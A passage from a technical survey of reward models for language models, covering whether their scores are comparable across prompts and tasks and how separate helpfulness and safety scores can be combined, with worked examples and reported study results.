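Another reading is that the question can be inferred from the solution. Suppose the question is how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 8, and the solution begins "12 boxes of 8 pens make 96 pens". A reader can reconstruct the question if it is deleted, and can still check the multiplication. If the question is changed to 15 boxes, the same solution is wrong and its score should fall. A competent human marker would respond to deleting or changing the question much as these reward models did.

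The wrong-question results support this reading and show that these reward models use the question when they have it. A score that ignored the question would pick the same solution whatever question came with it, but a wrong question removed much of the benefit of selection in the first row and nearly all of it in the second. With the Llama policy, the reward model did worse than no selection.

Some errors can't be detected without the question. A solution that misreads 12 as 21 and then correctly calculates 168 pens looks correct on its own. The weaker policy may make more mistakes of this kind, which would explain why deleting the question hurt it more, though Xu and colleagues didn't check this.

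Part of the quality of a mathematical response can therefore be judged without the prompt. Faulty arithmetic is a fault whatever the question, so a method that treated every prompt-free preference as bias would discard useful information in mathematics. Mathematics is unusually favourable, though, because solutions tend to restate the facts they depend on. By contrast, a reader without the flood report can judge whether a summary of it is fluent, but not whether the findings it gives are the main ones or even true.

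### What transfers from one task to others

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer to varying the task in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models on votes from public forums, where users rate different replies to the same question, and tested them on other kinds of request. They trained one seven-billion-parameter model only on the mathematics board of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It correctly predicted people's choices between general chatbot responses 62.9% of the time and scored 83.3% on RewardBench. The corresponding figures for a model trained on all the boards were 62.8% and 84.4%.

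The reward model therefore learned something from votes about mathematics that is also useful outside mathematics. The experiment doesn't show that what it learned is independent of the prompt. Both models receive the prompt as input, and they may have learned to reward answers that address the question, which depends on the prompt but matters in most tasks. The underlying language model had also learned a good deal about useful answers before it was trained on any votes, so the mathematics votes may mainly have trained it to express that knowledge as a score.

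The main experiment used about 15 million pairs from StackExchange and models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues measured the loss on twelve sets of comparisons, which they divide into three groups:

- Adversarial tests contain polished responses that are off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong. More training data reduced the loss for models of every size.
- Objective tests contain right and wrong answers to questions about mathematics, code, general knowledge and precise instructions. The largest model improved on all of these with more data. The smallest improved on none, and the middle one got worse on some of the harder tests.
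- Subjective tests record which response people or GPT-4 preferred. More data didn't help at any size, and sometimes the loss rose.

The subjective tests did not improve along with the others, as they should have if forum votes taught a single quality that all judges value. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the forum pairs in which people had preferred the longer response, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about level and the second rose. The model learned to use length first because it was an easy cue, then relied on it less as it found better ones, but some of the judges behind the subjective tests still favoured longer responses.

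Once the researchers adjusted statistically for length and formatting, an advantage appeared for the 72-billion-parameter model over the seven-billion one, except on the comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. Even with the adjustment, more training data didn't help, and the researchers don't explain why.

In a second test, the results depended on the benchmark's judge. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses, and the chosen responses became shorter as training went on. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, performance kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instructions, the largest model did best after only 0.6 million. The shift towards shorter responses counted as an improvement on Arena Hard but probably lowered scores on AlpacaEval.

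The forum votes did provide a better starting point for later training. After training on a further 7,000 human comparisons, the largest model's accuracy on code, where an answer can be right or wrong, was 69.3% with the forum stage and 60.8% without it. The forum stage helped much less with predicting people's choices between chatbot responses, raising accuracy from 64.8% to 66.7%.

### Rewarding fit to the prompt

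If relevance is what carries over between tasks, developers could try to measure it directly. Two methods from 2026 do this by working backwards from the response to the prompt.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of a prompt from features of a response to it. They use 20,000 prompts with four responses each, from different sources. The four responses share their subject matter but differ in traits such as flattery and padding, so the decoder learns to rely on the subject matter. Its prediction error, $s$, should be low if the response addresses the prompt.

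They add this error to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big),$$

where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected responses and $k$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the judgements call for a gap of 0.8, $k$ is 1, and the chosen response has an error 0.5 lower than the rejected one. The score gap then has to reach 1.3 to fit the judgements equally well. Training in effect subtracts $k$ times the error from each response's score.

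To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite preferred responses in a different style while keeping the facts. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it distinguished the responses people preferred from those they rejected only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the decoder adds something that human labels lack. It also suggests that both responses in a typical pair address the prompt and that people choose between them on other grounds. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' argument for the method, which assumes that preferred responses usually fit the prompt better.

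Even so, the extra term raised a nine-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. The term can't identify the better response on its own, but it may help by discouraging the model from learning stylistic shortcuts.

Refusals are an exception to the idea that a good response fits its prompt. If someone asks how to make a poison gas, a refusal may look off-topic compared with a response that explains how. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one.

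*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLIP, a method that scores responses using words instead of numerical representations. FLIP shows a language model only the response and asks it to infer the instruction behind it. The score is the overlap in wording between the inferred instruction and the real one. FLIP needs no preference data and is intended for small models that make poor judges.

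The table shows average results for 13 models with up to eight billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. It compares FLIP with the best of three ways of using the same models as judges.

| Kind of test | FLIP | Best judging method |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6% | 27.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 27.9% | 20.0% |
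| Mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| Precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% |

FLIP's reported average improvement over the judging methods is 79.6%, but those methods mostly scored at or below chance. FLIP is clearly useful only for finding responses that stay on topic. On facts and mathematics it barely beats guessing, and on precise instructions it does slightly worse. This is because a wrong answer, such as "12 boxes of 8 pens make 86 pens", can point to the same question as the correct one. The clues a reward model can use without seeing the question therefore can't establish whether the answer is right.

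The researchers also left out the safety test, because the correct response there is to refuse, and another test, because its one-word answers are too short to infer the questions from.

### Which features could carry over between tasks

Relevance to the prompt is the strongest candidate for a quality signal that carries over between tasks. FLIP detects it without any preference data, and forum votes make reward models better at detecting polished but irrelevant responses. But a reward model needs the prompt to judge relevance, so relevance isn't part of a score based on the response alone. It can also favor a worse response when the best one is a refusal.

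A reward model that learns to recognise sound reasoning in one task with right and wrong answers can probably recognise it in others. It can detect some errors from the response alone, as in arithmetic, but may need a large network to do so reliably in harder subjects. The gains on code and mathematics after training on StackExchange votes are consistent with this transfer but don't prove it. StackExchange has boards about programming and mathematics, so the model could have learned each subject separately.

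Length and layout are the clearest examples of features that don't depend on the prompt, but they are poor measures of quality. Reward models learn them early and can apply them to any task, yet judges disagree about whether more length or formatting is better, even on the same kind of request. Literary taste and the right degree of caution seem least likely to transfer between tasks. Geach's point applies most strongly to these, since knowing what makes a poem good is little help in judging a safety warning.

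Features that carry over between tasks don't provide a common unit for scoring summaries and bug fixes, and none of these experiments had anyone compare a summary with a bug fix.

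## Are the scores of existing reward models comparable across prompts?

Comparisons within a prompt do not determine its offset, the constant added to the scores of all its responses, but a trained network still assigns one to every prompt. In tests of pooled selection, the offsets of published reward models do carry information about which prompts received good responses, but they also contain large errors.

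### Rating a pooled selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their Poolwise method to test whether reward model scores are comparable across prompts. It takes responses that people have already rated, keeps the 30% that the reward model scores highest, and reports their average human rating. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately. The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with four responses to each. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

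Each reward model keeps 454 of 1,512 responses. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Six published reward models with seven to eight billion parameters reached averages between 3.20 and 3.33.

Most of the shortfall comes from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. Keeping each reward model's ranking within every prompt, but using the ratings to choose how many top responses to take from each prompt, would add 0.36 to 0.48 points to the average. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only another 0.04 to 0.06. The first gain is an upper limit because a single annotator's ratings are noisy, and choosing with those ratings exploits the noise too.

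### Subtracting a baseline from each prompt

If the offsets were arbitrary, removing them should do no harm. To test this, the researchers had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt. For each prompt, they then subtracted the references' mean score from every candidate's score, which they call reference centring. Centring can't change the order of two responses to the same prompt.

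Centring made the selected set worse for all six reward models:

| Reward model | Human judgements used in training | Average rating, raw scores | Change after centring | Responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
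| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

In the first row, the new responses averaged 2.65 and the ones they replaced averaged 3.31. Half the set changed, so the overall average fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65), or 0.33. That model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

This is surprising because the first three models learned from comparisons, and the usual loss on comparisons does not depend on the offsets. Yet two of those three lost the most when their offsets were removed.

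The most likely explanation is that the network uses the same weights to score responses to every prompt. If all four attempts at a hard request fail, they all get low scores, even though no labeller compared them with responses to an easier request.

The useful information in the offsets depends on the model reading the prompt. Across HelpSteer prompts, a model's mean score correlated with the mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The original correlations are somewhat inflated because both means cover the same four responses. When the scores and ratings came from different responses to each prompt, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of different responses correlated at only 0.38, which is not much higher.

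Centring discards this information because the reference responses tend to fail on the same prompts as the candidates. Suppose the candidates for an easy question all score 3 and its references average 3, while the candidates for a hard debugging request score 0 and its references average −1. After centring, the good answers score 0 and the poor repairs score 1. Something similar happened on HelpSteer, where the researchers sorted the prompts into thirds by how well people had rated the candidates. After centring, the top third had between 29 and 102 fewer places in the selected set, depending on the reward model, and the bottom third had between 28 and 91 more. A centred score measures how much better a response is than a typical attempt at the same prompt, which can be useful but is different from helpfulness as the annotators rated it.

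The loss also occurred outside HelpSteer. On summaries of news articles, centring reduced the share of key facts in the selected set for five of the six models. On prompts with precise instructions that a program can check, it lowered the pass rate by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six. Two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer. Using other models to write the references changed the size of the loss. Subtracting only a fraction of the baseline didn't help either, because the best fraction, chosen on one half of the prompts, was almost always zero.

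### How large the errors are

Offsets can be informative and still be wrong for whole groups of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, by length. Seventeen published models all gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although annotators rated the responses in both groups about equally helpful. A developer who selected training data by these scores would keep fewer responses to the longer prompts.

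A fixed cut-off can also keep a very different share of responses when it is applied to another dataset. The researchers set a cut-off that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, it kept between 26% and 35%, which is tolerable. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, since different models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses.

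Ranking policies by their average score has the same problem if each policy answers different prompts. In one test with twenty trials, five policies each answered a different mix of prompts. With some reward models, the ranking always matched the one from the full set of prompts, but with another it differed in twelve trials. Centring gave no clear improvement, even though removing offsets sounds sensible for this use.

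It is unclear from the human ratings how much scores should vary between prompts. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in human ratings and 45 to 65% of the variation in the scores of eighteen reward models. But each response had only one annotator, and the resulting noise makes the human share look too small. Correcting for this gives 32 to 55%, depending on how reliable a single annotator is, so the gap between the human and model figures may be smaller than it looks.

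On HelpSteer2, the human share is close to zero, both on the 519 validation prompts and on more than 10,000 training prompts. It is hard to believe that the average helpfulness of responses varies so little between prompts, since the set ranges from easy questions to hard ones. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, while HelpSteer's ratings were independent, so the HelpSteer2 annotators may have rated each response partly by comparison with the other. The datasets also differ in their annotators and in the source of their responses, and the researchers can't separate these causes. But if the order of rating is responsible, annotators can give relative ratings even on a scale from 0 to 4.

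### Fixing the level of the scores

The oldest remedy is to set a zero point. Before training InstructGPT's policy in 2022, OpenAI shifted all of the reward model's scores by one constant so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how prompts compare, because every score moves by the same amount. A developer could instead shift each task's scores separately, so that the demonstrations for each task average zero. That would change how summaries compare with bug fixes, but it assumes that the summaries people write are as good as their bug fixes.

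Ratings can set the level of each prompt separately, through the term in the loss that pulls a prompt's mean score towards its mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested that term by training three versions of a reward model. One version used the prompt's true mean rating as the target. Another used the mean rating of some other prompt, chosen at random, and a third left the term out. The researchers trained each version five times on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested it on 1,123 others. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters:

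| Target for the prompt's mean score | Average rating of the selected set | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own mean rating | 3.35 | 0.753 |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 3.23 | 0.747 |
| None | 3.23 | 0.761 |

The correct targets improved the selected set by 0.118 points over no target, and the difference was positive in all five runs. However, the model without a target ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately. Models with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.095. Most benchmarks measure within-prompt accuracy, and a developer who chose between these reward models on that basis would pick the wrong one for filtering data.

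The gain is modest because the model without a target already did well. Random selection would average 2.85, so that model achieved about three quarters of the improvement over random selection that the correct targets brought. Part of its improvement comes from ranking well within prompts, and the rest comes from offsets that it was not trained to produce.

A second experiment used 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and added an ordinary Bradley-Terry model for comparison. The model with correct targets selected a set rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's. When each model only had to pick the best of four responses to one prompt, the model with correct targets led by 0.016 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the Bradley-Terry model's disadvantage therefore came from comparing scores across prompts.

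Only a third of that 0.180 came from the targets, though. A model trained on the differences between ratings, with no target for the mean, beat the Bradley-Terry model by 0.120. One possible reason is that differences in ratings, unlike bare choices, measure how much better one response is, which fixes the scale of the model's scores.

It remains unclear whether better selection leads to better policies. The researchers trained one policy on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores. The two training sets shared slightly less than half of their contents, but judges didn't prefer either policy to the other, and neither clearly beat the starting model. The experiment can't show that the filters are equally good, because the judges were unreliable. In one version of the test, they gave the same verdict on at most 27% of prompts when the researchers swapped the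 order of the two responses.

### User reactions as absolute labels

Ratings are expensive to collect, but chatbot users often react to responses in their next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to estimate from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers recovered some more positive labels from context and dropped the remaining neutral cases. This left 186,000 responses, labelled from 1 (outright rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

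They used ordinal regression, which treats the labels as ordered but doesn't assume equal steps between them. For each response, the network estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

$$R = 1 + P(\text{label} > 1) + P(\text{label} > 2) + P(\text{label} > 3).$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the mean label the model predicts. Raising every score on one prompt would make these predictions worse, so the labels constrain each prompt's offset.

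WildReward was trained without preferences between responses to the same prompt, yet it ranked such responses about as well as conventional models. Its eight-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, where conventional models scored between 84.8% and 95.1%. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, it scored 69.7%, and the best conventional model scored 62.8%. Labels that span prompts can therefore train a network to rank responses within a prompt, much as the finding about offsets showed that comparisons within prompts give a network some information about score levels.

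To test comparability directly, Peng and colleagues collected 948 responses to different prompts, each with a positive or negative reaction. They measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, whatever the two prompts were. WildReward clearly beat several models trained on comparisons. But the test favoured WildReward, because it drew on the same collection of conversations as WildReward's training data and its labels came from a simplified version of the same process. The other models were also trained on different data, so the result doesn't show that ordinal regression caused the difference.

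On HelpSteer, that advantage disappeared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward selected a set rated 3.24, within the range of the six conventional models, and that centring lowered that rating by 0.165 points. WildReward's scores may be comparable across prompts for predicting how WildChat users react, but no better than the conventional models' scores for comparing helpfulness in general.

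The labels also don't depend only on users' reactions. gpt-oss-120b was instructed to rely on strong evidence in the user's message, but it could judge the response itself when the message was unclear. It could then label an unclear message as positive if it judged the response good, or as a rejection if it judged the response poor. Even a genuine reaction depends on what the user can notice. A user whose code crashes will complain at once, but one who reads a summary without the report may never learn that the summary left out the main finding.

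Changing a few labels can greatly affect how a reward model judges refusals. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases and corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on prompts where answering was right. Peng and colleagues present the correction as removing noise, and it did raise the average of the two figures, but it also made the model 25 points less accurate on harmless requests.

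The users who complained really were dissatisfied, so their complaints weren't noise in the ordinary sense. But the researchers decided that satisfaction was the wrong standard for harmful requests and replaced it for those requests. As a result, in most conversations a label of 3 or 4 means that the user was pleased, while in others it means that the chatbot was right to refuse.

### Asking which of two prompts got the better response

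Another way to learn the offsets is to show a judge responses to two different prompts and ask which is better. Sun and colleagues argue that this also produces more accurate labels. Judges find it easier to choose when one response is much better than the other, and responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

Their theorem assumes that every response to every prompt has a true value on one scale, and that the values of responses to a given prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, whose centre and width may vary between prompts. It also assumes that a judge's accuracy depends only on the difference in value between the two responses, and rises with that difference at a diminishing rate. Under these conditions, labels on pairs from different prompts are at least as accurate on average as labels on pairs from the same prompt.

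For example, suppose values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' average values also have a standard deviation of 1. The difference in value between two responses, $\Delta$, then has a standard deviation of 1.4 if they answer the same prompt and 2 if they answer different ones. If a judge chooses the better response with probability $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, about 73% of labels are correct for pairs from the same prompt and 78% for pairs from different prompts.

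The argument is weakest in assuming that a given difference is as easy to see across prompts as within one. A judge can compare two summaries of one report after reading the report once, but comparing a summary with a bug fix requires understanding both tasks and deciding what would make one response better than the other. If this added difficulty halved the judge's sensitivity, so that the probability became $\sigma(|\Delta|/2)$, only about 67% of the labels across prompts would be correct, and the advantage would be gone. If there is no true value on a common scale, the theorem implies nothing about accuracy.

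The experiments by Sun and colleagues couldn't test the assumption of a common scale across prompts, because the labels came from simulated judges instead of people. The judges were existing reward models, called "golden" reward models in the paper. The golden model scored both responses, and the simulation added labelling errors that became rarer as the difference in scores grew. A golden model returns one number for any prompt and response, so the simulation already had a common scale, and comparing across prompts was no harder than comparing within one. If the golden models were themselves trained on comparisons within prompts, as most reward models are, their training data never determined the offsets between prompts that they passed on through the labels.

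In this simulation, reward models trained on pairs from different prompts generally chose better responses than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The researchers trained the reward models on 40,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness or harmlessness data, using responses from six language models. They then had each reward model pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and scored the choice with the golden model.

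The benefit of comparing responses across prompts depended on how similar the responses to each prompt were. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, the reward model often learned very little from comparisons within prompts, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best with the worst, the two methods did about equally well. Randomly chosen pairs were closer to the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may well contain many pairs too similar to be informative.

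Best-of-500 selection depends only on the ranking of responses within each prompt, so these results show that comparisons across prompts can improve that ranking, but not whether they make scores more comparable across prompts. Selecting from responses pooled across prompts would have tested that.

### From prompts to tasks

None of these three studies tests whether scores are comparable across tasks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come nearest, since they use general requests, news summaries and precise instructions. But they select responses from each set separately and measure each set in its own unit (a helpfulness rating, a share of key facts or a pass rate), so they never compare a summary with a response from another set. HelpSteer's general requests include different kinds of work, but the results don't separate them by task.

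The WildChat test also mixes many kinds of request, with no separate results for each kind. Sun and colleagues took both responses in each comparison from the same dataset, so they never compared a helpful response with a harmless one.

A reward model's scores could be comparable across prompts within each task but not between tasks. Suppose a model scores working bug fixes above broken ones and faithful summaries above unfaithful ones, but scores every summary 2 points too high. Selecting the highest-scoring responses would work well within either task, but in a mixed pool it would keep poor summaries and discard working bug fixes. To detect this, researchers would need annotators to rate responses from both tasks by one standard, such as how useful each was to the person who asked, and would have to check that the annotators weren't grading summaries only against other summaries.

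## How can different standards be combined or stated openly?

A reward model trained on pooled judgements learns some mixture of the standards behind them, and nobody chooses that mixture directly. To control the mixture, a developer can score responses on each standard separately and combine the scores with a formula, or give the reward model written instructions on which standard to apply.

### What a weighted sum trades away

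The simplest formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y),$$

where $r_i$ is the score on standard $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight.

Suppose one reward model scores answers to the question about household cleaners for usefulness and another scores them for caution. Each score is measured relative to the same reference answer, so it equals the log-odds that a judge prefers the answer to the reference. Both scores have a weight of 1 when they are combined.

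| Answer | Judges who find it more useful than the reference | Usefulness score | Judges who find it more cautious | Caution score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 6.9 | 1% | −4.6 | 2.3 |
| B | 75% | 1.1 | 75% | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Answer A wins even though 99 in 100 judges find it less cautious than the reference, because its large lead in usefulness outweighs that failure. Much of that lead comes from the difference between pleasing 99% of judges and pleasing 99.9%, which hardly matters to anyone reading the answer.

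Doubling the weight on caution puts B ahead, by 3.3 to −2.3, but A could still win with a higher usefulness score. A score of 13 would be enough, and Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit.

With a weighted sum, some compromise answers can't rank first under any weights. For example, three answers might score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on the two standards. If the weights sum to 1, one of the lopsided answers always totals at least 5 and the balanced one always totals 4, so a developer who wants the balanced answer needs a different formula.

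### Switching between two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2*, the model's 2023 report, explains that the two goals can conflict, and that a single reward model would also have to learn to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. Each of Meta's reward models was the more accurate one on its own kind of comparison. (Bai and colleagues had found that large reward models could learn both standards from pooled data, so the case for separation is weaker for large models.)

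In reinforcement learning, Meta switched between the two scores instead of adding them. Write $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The combined score was

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15, \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The threshold of 0.15 was meant to catch unsafe responses to any prompt. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it caught were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. Meta then converted the scores to log-odds and standardised them so that they would balance properly against the penalty for drift.

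The switch stops a high helpfulness score from offsetting a safety failure that the safety model detects. If an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.14, its reward is 0.14. But if its safety score rises to 0.16, the reward jumps to 0.9, and a 0.02 difference in the safety score could easily be noise in the safety model.

A useless answer can also rank below an unsafe one. If an answer scores 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.05, which is less than the 0.14 for the unsafe answer. The two scores are never added, but one answer's helpfulness score is still compared with another's safety score. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a flat refusal gets the same reward as a careful explanation that is equally safe.

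A fixed threshold also depends on each prompt's offset, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine. Meta's results are somewhat reassuring, because the reward models' scores agreed well overall with three annotators' ratings of responses on a seven-point scale.

*Llama 2* reports that the final chat model beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge. That result reflects several rounds of training, so it is weak evidence for the effect of the switch. By 2026, developers were also switching between different kinds of reward, as AgentOmnia does with its router.

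### Weights that depend on the prompt

A less abrupt method lets the weights change gradually from prompt to prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response, and much less when somebody wants help with mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts ratings on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and sets the weights:

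$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big), \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1.$$

Scores on most of the objectives rose with length, so the researchers subtract a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity score from each objective's score. They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average effect of length, but a corrected score might still reward padding in summaries and punish useful detail in advice, because opposite errors can cancel out in the average.

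The researchers train ArmoRM in two stages. The model first learns to predict the ratings, using features from an existing Bradley-Terry model with eight billion parameters. The researchers then freeze everything except the gate, which they train on pairwise preferences. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The gate may account for only part of the overall improvement, since ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings.

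The gate learns its weights from people's choices between responses to the same prompt, so it can copy the priorities behind those choices, but this training doesn't test whether the priorities were right. The gate can also create score offsets between prompts. Suppose typical responses score 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. A typical response then gets 0.77 on a prompt where safety has 90% of the weight and 0.53 on one where helpfulness has 90%, even though the second response is no worse than the first. In practice this may not matter much, because ArmoRM selected a better-rated set than the other five published models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer.

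*PrefMoE* (2026) describes a reward model that uses a gate to blend several expert components, because different annotators may apply different criteria. The model scores sequences of states and actions rather than text. Weights that change with the input also make a reward model harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying how reward models work internally, warns that no single direction in ArmoRM's internal state represents "higher reward", because the direction varies with the prompt.

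### Making a sum act more like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, still use a sum but change the terms they add. They want the policy to write responses that are good on every standard, and they call a response good on a standard if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this preference is $\sigma(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x))$, where $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference answer's score.

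If the judgements on different standards are independent, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. To favour responses in line with the product, the reward therefore has to be its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i \ln \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

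Each term levels off towards zero when a response is clearly better than the reference. When a response is far worse, the term drops by about one point for each further point the response loses. In the example about cleaners, answer A now totals $\ln 0.999 + \ln 0.01$, or −4.6, and answer B totals $2 \ln 0.75$, or −0.6. With $\beta = 1$, training on the plain sum would slightly favour A, while training on the transformed sum favours B by a factor of 56. Raising A's usefulness from 99% to 99.9% makes A ten times as likely under the plain sum, but only 1% more likely under the transformed sum.

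Subtracting the reference score also removes the prompt's offset. Without this step, a formula that bends at a fixed point would give different results for scores that fit the comparisons equally well.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained a small reward model on each kind, then trained a policy on the combined reward. For the plain weighted sum, they tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model rated it above the starting policy's median on both standards. The transformed sum succeeded more often, both in reinforcement learning and when used to pick the best of up to 191 responses. The advantage appeared even when the policy had barely moved from its starting point. At that stage the policy does little to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the researchers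 credit the "and" effect.

When models were trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made results worse.

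The independence assumption can produce large errors. Suppose 60% of judges find an answer useful enough and 60% find it cautious enough. The formula multiplies these figures and gives a 36% chance that a judge finds it both. The true figure is 60% if the same judges approve on both counts, and 20% if the two groups overlap as little as possible. Scores from separate reward models for usefulness and caution don't show which case applies.

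The formula also has no explicit weights, but the reference answers have much the same effect. A lower reference for helpfulness makes the helpfulness term level off sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. For reinforcement learning, the weighted sum had worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues set a somewhat higher reference for helpfulness to match.

Later systems limit gains in other ways. AgentOmnia converts every result to 0 or 1, which is a blunter cap because a response gains nothing beyond a pass. Normalising several rewards during training changes how much each one counts, but when the normalised rewards are summed, a high one can still offset a low one.

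### Telling the reward model which standard applies

All these formulas need separate scores for standards the developer has picked in advance. A reward model that accepts text could instead take the standard as part of its input. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) call such additions context, which might be a criterion, a description of the user, or the situation that led to the request.

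They split a reward model's error into two parts. Let $z$ be a context, $p(z \mid x)$ the probability that it applies to prompt $x$, and $\Delta_z$ the true gap between two responses' scores in that context. Hats mark the reward model's estimates. If the overall gap $\Delta$ is the average over contexts, then

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\,\big(p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)\big).$$

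The second sum takes away $\sum_z \hat p(z \mid x)\hat\Delta_z$ and puts back the $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\hat\Delta_z$ that the first one removed. The size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|.$$

The first part is the error in judging responses once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context.

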